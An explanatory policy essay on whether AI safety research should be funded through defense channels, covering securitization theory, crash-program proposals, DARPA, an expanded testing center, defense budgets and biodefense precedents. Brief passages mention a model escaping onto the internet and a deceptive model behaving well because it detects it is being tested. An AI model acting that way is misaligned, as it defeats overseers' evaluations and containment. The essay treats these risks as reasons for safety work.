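# Funding AI Safety as National Security: The Case for Defense Money and Its Hazards

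## What does it mean to frame AI risk as national security?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI companies, charities and small civilian government programs pay for most of it. Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI want governments to treat the danger as a matter of national security, partly because defense budgets are far larger than what civilian agencies spend on it. Their proposals range from a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", named after the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, to research programs at DARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the US military. The first of these DARPA programs began in 2026. Critics say military money could speed up an arms race, make the research more secretive, let the armed forces set its priorities, and end up funding stronger AI instead of safer AI.

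### The dangers, and the research on them

Most of the argument concerns misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm by someone using an AI tool, such as a criminal who breaks into a network or a novice who gets help making a pathogen. An accident is unintended harm caused by a system that fails at the job people gave it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

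The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Criminals and state-associated hackers already use AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The same report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. But its evidence stops before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, and models have advanced a great deal since. A newer assessment led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, counts misuse and failures in critical systems among harms that are already happening. It describes catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching, with triggers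 that are still poorly understood. It does not cover military uses of AI.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes "catastrophic" from "existential" events by how well states can cope, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilization or in human extinction. CNAS wants security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which it considers less speculative and often closer to problems they already work on, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack, and financial meltdown.

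Safety research tries to make such outcomes less likely. It includes work on alignment (trying to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend), interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model, for example to detect deception), robustness (reliable behavior under unusual or hostile conditions), and control (safeguards that hold even if a model has bad aims). Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, such as work alone for a week instead of a day, whether or not it makes them safer. Plenty of work fits both categories, since a system that follows orders more reliably is also more useful to whoever gives the orders.

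*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a response by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy to the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute, observes that English speakers use "safety" for general harms and "security" where they fear an attacker. It argues that attending only to misuse is like worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is sound. The distinction matters to anyone seeking security funding for safety work. A security agency will recognize an AI-assisted bioweapon as ordinary business because there is a perpetrator, but a power-grid failure caused by an unreliable model has none. Loss of control is harder to classify, because there may be something like an opponent, but it is the developer's own product.

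### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call this process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts urgent and unusual measures against it. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver began the theory in a 1989 working paper and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* traces it back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that saying certain sentences performs an action. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married by saying it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver applied this idea to the word "security". He argued that an official who uses the word moves an issue into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block the threat.

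In the 1998 book's account, a speaker, or "securitizing actor", tells an audience that some danger threatens the survival of something the audience values, called the "referent object". This is usually a state, but it can be a people, an economy or a civilization. The speaker then says that only extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending outside the usual procedures, can save it. The appeal to survival matters most because it puts the issue ahead of every other. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) quotes the book's paraphrase of this reasoning: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant".

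Saying all this is only a "securitizing move". Taureck explains that securitization has happened once the audience accepts that the speaker may go beyond rules that would otherwise apply. Lobbyists and pressure groups can attempt a move, just as presidents can. Many moves fail, and Baele and Thomson note that success depends on conditions such as the setting and the speaker's legitimacy.

*Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains every element:

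- **Speaker:** a former OpenAI researcher, whose standing comes from having worked inside a leading lab.
- **Existential threat:** an authoritarian rival, above all China, gets superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first.
- **Referent object:** the "free world", with the United States as its representative.
- **Audience:** officials in Washington, and people in the AI industry who might influence them.
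- **Extraordinary measures:** a government project to build the technology, under heavy secrecy.

Aschenbrenner's essay is an attempt to frame AI risk as a matter of national security. Its success depends on whether its audience came to accept that framing, not on whether his forecast was right.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) write in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization means the portrayal of a threat was persuasive, not that the threat endangers anyone's survival. In 2002 the US government persuaded Congress that Iraqi weapons of mass destruction justified authorizing a war, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. People also sometimes remain unconvinced of a real danger. If Congress one day votes billions of dollars to defend the country against rogue AI, the vote will be poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, because it will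 mainly reflect what members of Congress believe.

Wæver regarded securitization as a failure to handle an issue through normal politics, and he preferred to move issues back into ordinary debate. Taureck argues that this preference can be separated from the theory, which describes what the security label does and leaves open whether anyone should use it. An advocate of defense funding can therefore accept the theory without sharing Wæver's preference.

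Not all security talk invokes an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press, and found two styles in the government documents. Threat-based texts name an adversary and call for exceptional action. Risk-based texts describe diffuse future harms and recommend precautions, mostly through regulation. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, language about militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages and language about regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The sample is small, and counts of vocabulary cannot show what any audience accepted, but the large contrast suggests that "framing AI as national security" can mean quite different things in different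 government offices. The CNAS primer is nearer the risk-based end. It calls catastrophic AI risk a critical threat to the nation, but it recommends better testing, contingency planning and more careful terminology, which hardly counts as securitization under the strict 1998 definition.

### When humanity is the thing to be protected

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole, not one nation. The best-known AI example is the one-sentence statement issued in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the technical and scientific texts in their sample shared this global outlook, though Aschenbrenner's essay did not.

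The two framings point toward different policies. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, associates the national framing with power and defense, and the humanity-wide framing with collaboration, mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty. It is also harder to win support for the humanity-wide framing. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver recall securitization theory's earlier explanation that states and similar groups readily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of everyone struggles to find an audience. The political scientist Nathan Sears found that national framings have tended to crowd out humanity-wide ones.

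Protecting one country need not make others less safe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons for purely national reasons and so requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology. This makes other countries safer too, without any negotiation. Conflict arises when countries fear each other's progress in AI, because the steps each takes to protect itself then threaten the other.

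### How defense money reaches research

A defense channel is a route by which public money reaches research through a military, intelligence or nuclear-weapons agency. In the United States, Congress governs these routes with two kinds of law. The National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, sets policy, creates programs and states how much the Pentagon may spend on them. The money itself comes from an appropriations act. The Armed Services committees draft the authorization, and the Appropriations committees draft the spending bill. The appropriators can give a program less than its authorized sum, or nothing. Congress can also order the Pentagon to start something without adding money, and officials then have to pay for it from funds they already hold. A sum that Congress has "authorized" for AI safety is therefore a statement of intent,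 and whether the money exists depends on the appropriation.

The Pentagon sorts research by its distance from use, under codes that begin with 6:

- **6.1, basic research,** seeks understanding with no particular product in view. A theory of why trained models pursue goals their designers did not choose would fit here.
- **6.2, applied research,** works toward a recognized need, such as a method for detecting hidden sabotage in a model.
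- **6.3, advanced technology development,** builds prototypes and tests them in realistic conditions. A monitoring system on trial with a military AI agent would qualify.

University groups do much of the work in defense budget category 6.1 and usually publish it. By 6.3, the researchers are more often contractors building something for a military customer. From 6.4 upward, the money mostly goes to developing, testing and upgrading military equipment. Two grants labeled "AI safety" can therefore produce very different work.

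DARPA spends across all three categories. The Eisenhower administration created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It has no laboratories of its own. Instead, program managers, who typically stay only a few years, set a technical problem, choose teams from universities and companies to work on it, and close the program when its term ends. This approach suits hard, well-defined questions better than fields that need steady support for decades.

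### Three claims that people run together

People who call AI safety a national security issue may be making any of three claims, each of which requires a separate argument: that AI threatens the nation's security, that security agencies should pay for safety research, or that security agencies should run AI development.

Whether AI threatens national security depends on what the systems can do and who might use them. Someone can believe that it does and still want a civilian science agency to fund the remedy. CNAS considers AI a national security threat and recommends that defense and other departments study the risks of putting it into sensitive systems, but does not ask them to take over AI development. The case for defense funding can also be made without broad claims about threats, because an army that buys AI systems needs them to work and can reasonably pay for research on reliability.

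Government control of development is a far bigger step, and it need not involve safety research. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a capability research program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to speed up the creation of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Safety policy also doesn't always require a security label. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers already meet reporting duties much like those the Biden order placed on AI developers, and nobody had to declare an emergency to impose them.

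Security officials can also gain a role in AI without anyone making the argument about survival. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its stated aims, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), were to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. The task force's job is to coordinate federal efforts, a more limited role than running AI development.

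The claims are therefore logically separate, but they may be hard to keep separate in politics. Wæver warned that those in power can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and that the state and its elites ultimately decide what the special right covers. A researcher who tells a congressional committee that AI threatens the nation, hoping for a 6.1 grant, also gives an argument to any member who wants the Pentagon to build the technology itself.

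## What has been proposed, and how much money is at stake?

People describe very different proposals as a security program for AI safety. Some would have the government train models stronger than any company can afford to build. Others would hire about a hundred people to test companies' existing models. Some people also use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for a plan to make AI safe, while others use it for a plan to get powerful AI before China does.

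### A crash program for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023. He explained the idea a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then expected a weak form of artificial general intelligence in 2026, and Hammond thought ordinary rulemaking would be far too slow. He gave the project five functions:

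1. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and agree on shared safety protocols, which Hammond hoped would calm the race among them.
2. The government would build its own data centers under the highest security, with no connection to outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet.
3. The companies would have to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside the secure facilities.
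4. Academics and other outside scientists would get testbeds for studying the insides of large models.
5. Federal agencies would get a computing platform for training their own models, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

The companies would have to join. Hammond wanted officials from the Energy Department, or from another civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to run the venture and sort AI research into three tiers, like those for biology labs. Companies could do "green" work freely, such as building products on existing models. "Orange" work meant developing models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and companies doing it would have to accept audits and keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. "Red" work, the largest training runs, could happen only in government data centers. Hammond expected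 the thresholds to change as methods improved. They would have had to change substantially, since every leading commercial model in 2026 is much stronger than GPT-4.

This safety project would build frontier models itself. Hammond wanted the government to pay for models far beyond what companies could profitably train, including some that people had reason to think were dangerous. He saw no other way to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. Researchers could also deliberately train models to misbehave, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed, and study how they go wrong.

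Hammond admitted that the project might produce the uncontrollable superintelligence that people fear. But he argued that if alignment is as hard as the most pessimistic people think, either everyone is doomed anyway or the project will turn up solid evidence for stopping AI development. This leaves out the possibility that alignment is hard but solvable with another ten years of work. If so, a government that hurries to build the most dangerous model first will have lost the time it needed to solve the problem.

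Judd Rosenblatt made a vaguer request in *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal commentary written around the start of Donald Trump's second term. Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research and could expect to compete for the money. He asked for "massively increased funding" for neglected, "moonshot" approaches to alignment, and wanted many unconventional ideas pursued at once. He didn't name a sum, an agency or any of the ideas. He said that the best alignment research also makes AI more capable, and that the project should prioritize both. He argued entirely from national interest, saying that an unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would.

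### Research programs in the style of DARPA

Hammond mentioned DARPA-style projects and competitions as one way to distribute the research money in his plan. They could also be funded without the rest of the plan, and would cost much less. In the late 2010s, DARPA was already funding research on making AI systems easier to understand and harder to fool, and it began another program, AI Forge, in 2026.

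Besides multiyear programs, DARPA funds "seedlings", small projects meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". It also offers prizes of up to $10 million to inventors who would not normally work with the military. Seedlings and prizes suit Rosenblatt's neglected ideas better than a Manhattan Project does, because most unconventional ideas fail and a failed seedling costs little.

DARPA's limits come from its purpose and its size. Its stated mission is to create technological surprise as well as prevent it, and it expects partners to turn its results into military or commercial technology. Its annual budget, about $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026, would not pay for the chips in the largest private data centers, so it is too small to build frontier models.

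### A government project to build advanced AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that Washington will be drawn into running the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it absurd to leave that to a startup. In his account, the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and the venture builds a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars.

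Aschenbrenner's plan provides for safety mainly by making time for it. He argued that companies in a close race can't risk stopping to fix problems, while a government project well ahead of China could use some months of its lead to work on alignment. This works only if the lead is real and the people in charge choose to use it that way.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had a simpler aim in 2024, when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). It also proposed long-term contracts for AI and data-center companies, and top priority for AI in defense supply chains. Energy Secretary Chris Wright expressed much the same aim in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

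Rosenblatt's article shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. He agreed with the commission that the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI, and asked only that alignment be one of its priorities. A member of Congress could vote for the commission's program and believe they were voting for safety.

### A civilian center with a security mission

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and has been called CAISSI since 2026. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes enlarging it into "CAISI+".

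The expanded center would test whether models can help with weapons and whether they show tendencies such as deception and power-seeking, and it would fund research on alignment and control. Its access to the White House would make it a security body. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the authority to put threat assessments in the President's Daily Brief, call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees, and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings".

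CAISI+ would not train frontier models, so it would need little computing power. A Federation of American Scientists memo suggests 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. But some tests require a copy of a company's model weights, and others use data on nuclear weapons design, so even a civilian testing center would hold secrets that make it an obvious target for foreign spies. The memo calls for a standard of security that no existing data center meets.

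*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November without a sponsor's name on it, instead proposes regulation framed as national security, with no budget and no new center. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to jointly write a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check safeguards while models are still in development, much as examiners do at large banks. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to pass independent tests, as weapons do, and companies that hide serious risks could face penalties. The companies would pay most of the cost of the safeguards.

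Congress has begun to consider similar ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one still a discussion draft, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Neither the bills nor the audit deadline depends on defense research money.

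| Proposal | Sum named | What it would provide | Who would run it | Secrecy | Builds frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AI safety | "Several billion" dollars for training | Secure data centers, dangerous experimental models, interpretability work | Energy Department or another civilian agency | Top secret for the riskiest work, testbeds for outside scientists | Yes |
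| Moonshot alignment funding | None | Many unconventional alignment projects | Unstated | Unstated | Unclear, but capability is one of its aims |
| DARPA-style programs | Varies by program | Research by outside teams for a few years | DARPA | Varies by program | No |
| Aschenbrenner's government project | About $1 trillion for computing | Superintelligence, with safety work if there is a lead | Government and AI companies together | Very high | Yes |
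| US-China Commission's project | None | Artificial general intelligence | Executive branch, with contractors | Unstated | Yes |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Testing, warnings, safety research | Commerce Department | High for weights and weapons data | No |
| Hazard scale and examiners | None | Safety rules and inspections | Several agencies | Public scale, confidential inspections | No |

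### The trouble with the nuclear comparison

The Manhattan Project had one product to deliver, an atomic bomb, and its scientists saw it work in a test in New Mexico in July 1945. A crash program for alignment, by contrast, would be hard to run because researchers don't agree on what would show that a very capable model is safe. Even good behavior in a test might not show it, since a deceptive model might behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

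Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies do most AI research. Experts disagree about the risks, and AI develops quickly and unpredictably.

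The role of companies matters most for these proposals. In 1942 the government could get most of the people it needed by hiring university physicists. In 2026 AI companies employ many of the leading experts and control much of the hardware, so Hammond would compel the companies to take part and Aschenbrenner would bring them in as partners.

Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to a single person. One American can order a nuclear launch, and the head of one AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a launched missile does its damage directly, while a released model does harm later, when people with bad intentions get hold of it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons also wants the government to have more time to deal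 with the threats from advanced AI, whereas a Manhattan Project is meant to build something sooner.

Hammond conceded that his analogy was imperfect and used it only to point out that the original project tried to master a dangerous technology instead of slowing it down. Hatz offers a better defense, that an analogy can be useful even where the resemblance is poor. It can supply concepts, show which policies are likely to fail, and make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. In the years after 1945, for example, officials seriously considered giving control of atomic technology to an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. Rosenblatt could also point out that the wartime engineers tried several ways of making bomb fuel at once because they didn't know which would work. He wants roughly the same approach for alignment.

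The reply justifies using the comparison to get people to listen, but not copying the Manhattan Project, and some of the nuclear lessons count against the proposals. Hatz describes a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted that Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite its security. Ord concluded that rivals would also stay close behind a secret AI project, which would leave very little time for safety work at the end. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's project may never have a lead it could use for that work.

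Hatz found researchers fairly optimistic that domestic AI safety rules could build on proven methods from nuclear plants and other dangerous industries. This finding favors the hazard scale and the examiners over any of the crash programs.

### What one percent would buy

CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year in mid-2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon, about 145,000 times as much.

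Hammond put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars, which is on the low side. The project cost about $2 billion at the time. Consumer prices rose roughly seventeenfold between 1945 and 2023, which gives about $34 billion. An index of prices across the whole economy rose less and gives about $25 billion. The project lasted about four years, so its total cost shouldn't be compared directly with an annual budget. Hammond's figure works out at about $6 billion a year.

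Several defense budgets could plausibly include safety research. DARPA received $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The trade publication MeriTalk reports a request of $25.7 billion for defense science and technology. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, lists three AI items totaling $48.9 billion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The Congressional Research Service puts the request for all military research, development and testing at $343.7 billion, while the Senate's bill has $203 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

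| Budget | Size | Status | One percent | Compared with CAISI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, in total | $24 billion | Spent in the 1940s | $240 million | 24 times |
| DARPA, 2026 | $4.3 billion | Enacted | $43 million | 4 times |
| DARPA, 2027 | $5.0 billion | Requested | $50 million | 5 times |
| Defense science and technology, 2027 | $25.7 billion | Requested | $257 million | 26 times |
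| Pentagon AI items, 2027 | $48.9 billion | Requested | $489 million | 49 times |
| Military research and testing, 2027 | $203 billion | In the Senate's bill | $2.0 billion | 203 times |
| Military research and testing, 2027 | $343.7 billion | Requested | $3.4 billion | 344 times |

The cheapest version of CAISI+ would cost $67 million a year, slightly more than 1 percent of DARPA's budget. The Pentagon's AI request is larger, and 1 percent of it would cover the most expensive version three times over.

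The AI request is also the least certain money in the table. All $48.9 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, outside the annual spending bills. In August, McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that none of the committees' bills had taken up the reconciliation request. Later that month, CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) called the request's fate uncertain. Senate appropriators did move nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into their regular bill, including funds for missile defense and F-35 fighters.

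The AI money isn't meant for safety either. The Department of War wants $46 billion of it for government-owned computing: a "strategic training core", regional centers at home and abroad, and computers in containers for use in the field. Another $500 million would go to projects in areas such as cyber operations, intelligence reporting and maintenance. The remaining $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified. None of the public descriptions mentions alignment research. The computing centers look a little like the ones in Hammond's plan, but they lack its outside scientists and would cost nearly twice what he proposed for his entire Manhattan Project.

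Advocates would therefore have to persuade someone to give up part of a budget that already has a purpose. Even AI that the president wants can lack dedicated funding. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that in June 2026 the White House ordered security agencies to adopt AI faster, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request that set aside nothing for the necessary software. Military commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Lackey has a financial interest because his company sells this kind of software, but the competition for funds is real.

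Pentagon budget requests can grow very fast for high priorities. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the administration sought $54.6 billion for a little-known office that works on autonomous systems, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. The Senate's bill highlights list an additional $3 billion for the office.

### How fast could researchers spend it?

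The Federation of American Scientists expects CAISI+ to need 80 to 150 technical staff. Dividing its annual budget by those numbers gives roughly $0.8 million to $1 million per person, including computing, security and support. This is a crude measure, and university research would cost less, but it gives a sense of scale:

- One percent of DARPA's 2027 request would support 50 to 60 people.
- One percent of the Pentagon's AI request would support about 470 to 580.
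- One percent of the request for military research and testing would support 3,300 to 4,100.
- A program at the Manhattan Project's pace, $6 billion a year, would support 5,800 to 7,200.

Nobody keeps an official count of trained safety researchers, but informal estimates in 2025 put the number doing technical work full time at several hundred. The field could easily absorb one percent of DARPA's budget. Absorbing one percent of the AI request might require the field to double in size, and spending the larger sums would require thousands of people who have not yet trained for the work.

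Hiring would also take time, even with special hiring rules and competitive pay. Under the plan for CAISI+, the center would recruit its technical staff 12 to 18 months after the start and reach full capacity only after that. Some recruits would already be working on safety at companies and nonprofits, so hiring them would move research around without adding much. Hammond saw this problem and wanted established groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center to help set the project's priorities, or even to run it, so that the government would not duplicate their work or crowd it out.

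He also thought limited access explained part of the shortage. In 2023 few researchers could study large models without restrictions, and fewer still had the computing power for extensive tests. Interpretability was labor-intensive, so he imagined government data centers serving as a "jobs program" for it. If he was right, money for testbeds would make existing researchers more productive and draw in people from neighboring fields. AI agents that do research could help a small workforce do more, though they also need computing power.

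Computing can use up money much faster than hiring can. Hammond estimated that training GPT-4 cost up to $200 million, enough to employ about 200 people for a year at the rates above. At around $30,000 per chip, the 200,000 chips in xAI's cluster would cost $6 billion. The "several billion dollars" Hammond had in mind would therefore no longer put the government years ahead of industry. The 512 chips that CAISI+ might need for its tests would cost about $15 million.

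An agency under pressure to spend billions on AI safety within a year or two would have trouble spending that much on researchers or tests. It could more easily buy chips and train very large models, which would bring it close to the project the US-China Commission wanted. Slower funding would reduce that pressure. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a five-year authorization for CAISI+, with an independent review after three years, so that Congress can adjust the center's size as it learns what the staff can do.

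## Does a security label actually bring more money?

The case for defense funding assumes that Congress spends more on a problem once officials call it a threat to national security. Three older issues allow a rough test: biological weapons after 2001, the nuclear arsenal that the Soviet Union left behind, and climate change. US spending on biodefense nearly quadrupled in one year. A new program to deal with the Soviet weapons received several hundred million dollars a year. Officials also called climate change a security threat for years, but little new climate money can be attributed to the label. The label seems to bring in the most money when something frightening has already happened. So far, it has brought very little to the government's AI safety testers.

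### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Congress reacted within months, as the yearly totals in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* show:

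| Fiscal year | All bioweapons defense | Health department | Defense Department | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1,327 million | $324 million | $734 million | $40 million |
| 2002 | $4,970 million | $2,980 million | $1,046 million | $76 million |
| 2003 | $5,604 million | $4,035 million | $1,053 million | $90 million |
| 2004 | $7,206 million | $3,704 million | $1,246 million | $115 million |
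| 2005 | $9,509 million | $4,148 million | $1,335 million | $116 million |
| 2006 | $6,722 million | $4,090 million | $1,679 million | $114 million |
| 2007 (estimate) | $6,222 million | $4,044 million | $1,406 million | $122 million |

"Prevention" here means stopping anyone from acquiring biological weapons, for example through export controls. Several departments share that work, so the columns overlap. The totals for 2004 and 2005 include $3.4 billion for Project BioShield, a long-term fund for buying vaccines and drugs.

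Biodefense funding lasted for more than a decade after the anthrax letters. *Avoiding the Plague*, a report from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, uses a different count and puts 2007 funding at about $8 billion, some 330 percent above the level before September 11 after adjusting for inflation. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, found that civilian biodefense still received $5.6 billion in 2012.

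Most of the money did not go to the military. The Defense Department's share fell from 55 percent in 2001 to 23 percent in 2007. The health department became the main spender, and spending on biodefense research at its National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from $53 million in 2001 to $1.8 billion in 2004. A security label can therefore bring in a lot of money without sending it through the military. The AI equivalent would be Congress responding to a scare by expanding NIST instead of DARPA.

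Much of the spending would have been useful even if no terrorist had attempted another attack. Sell and Watson sorted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefense funding, from 2001 through the 2014 budget proposal, by purpose and found that 82 percent went to programs that also had other goals, such as basic research on infection and extra hospital capacity for disasters. AI safety researchers who want security money hope for a similar budget, one that Congress approves out of fear of an enemy but that also pays for general work on reliability.

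But some microbiologists thought they had lost funding because of it. *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* (California Healthline) reports that more than 700 of them signed an open letter to the director of NIH in 2005. They complained that funds for bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had grown fifteenfold since 2001. Grants to study ordinary model microbes had fallen by 41 percent over the same period, by the letter's count, as reported by UCSF (2005). The signers thought tuberculosis and drug-resistant pneumonia mattered more to public health. Health officials replied that the counts were incomplete. They also pointed out that anthrax and plague research had previously drawn on general microbiology funds, so the new budget freed some of that money for other germs.

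Programs closest to everyday public health also proved easier to cut later. The proposed 2014 budget gave state and local preparedness 30 percent less than it received in 2002, and hospital preparedness 46 percent less than in 2006.

Prevention is the category in the table most like AI safety research, since it tries to stop the catastrophe instead of cleaning up afterward. Its funding tripled between 2001 and 2007, but its share of the total fell from 3 percent to 2 percent. The increase would have delighted someone running a small prevention program, though anyone who thought prevention was the best use of biodefense money would have noticed its shrinking share.

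The label probably could not have done all this without the letters. Congress had just seen thousands of people die in one attack, and the next one reached its own offices. It was also already partway through doubling NIH's entire budget between 1998 and 2003. Officials had worried about bioterrorism since the 1990s, and after the Oklahoma City bombing Congress passed a law in 1996 that regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens. Yet the health department was still spending only $324 million on biodefense in 2001. The big increase came after people died, so the case is better evidence that attacks raise budgets than that labels do.

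### What else the biodefense money paid for

The new research needed special laboratories. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories handle microbes that can cause serious or fatal infections, such as the anthrax bacterium. Level 4, the highest, is for the likes of Ebola. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted the laboratories in one federal register of sites that hold the most dangerous pathogens. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives these figures:

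| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People with approved access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget of the inspecting office | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

An inspector had about 17 of these laboratories to cover in 2004 and about 49 in 2008. The number of level 4 laboratories rose from five to seven by mid-2009, and plans already under way would bring it to 13.

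The figures include no matching count from before the attacks because full registration began only in late 2003. Some of the early growth may come from existing laboratories joining the register. Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, told Congress that the expansion was partly a response to the global spread of emerging infectious diseases, so bioterrorism was not the only motive for building.

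By 2010 the register held 1,495 laboratories, but nobody oversaw the total number. GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories in the country, and all 12 said no. Each agency had built what it thought it needed with the money Congress gave it. GAO recommended that the president's national security advisor name a single body to determine how many laboratories the country needed and how much risk they added. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), the national security staff replied that spending resources this way was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security" but did not explain what criteria they had used.

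The White House science office disputed both that the number of laboratories had grown and that the risk had increased. GAO answered the point about risk with basic probability. If each laboratory has a chance *p* of a serious accident in a year, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident among *n* laboratories is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 0.1 percent, the yearly chance of at least one serious accident is 34 percent for 415 laboratories and 74 percent for 1,362. Better equipment could lower *p* enough to cancel the effect, and research in these laboratories may prevent far more deaths than their accidents cause. But an agency would have to do the calculations to find out, and no agency was responsible for doing them.

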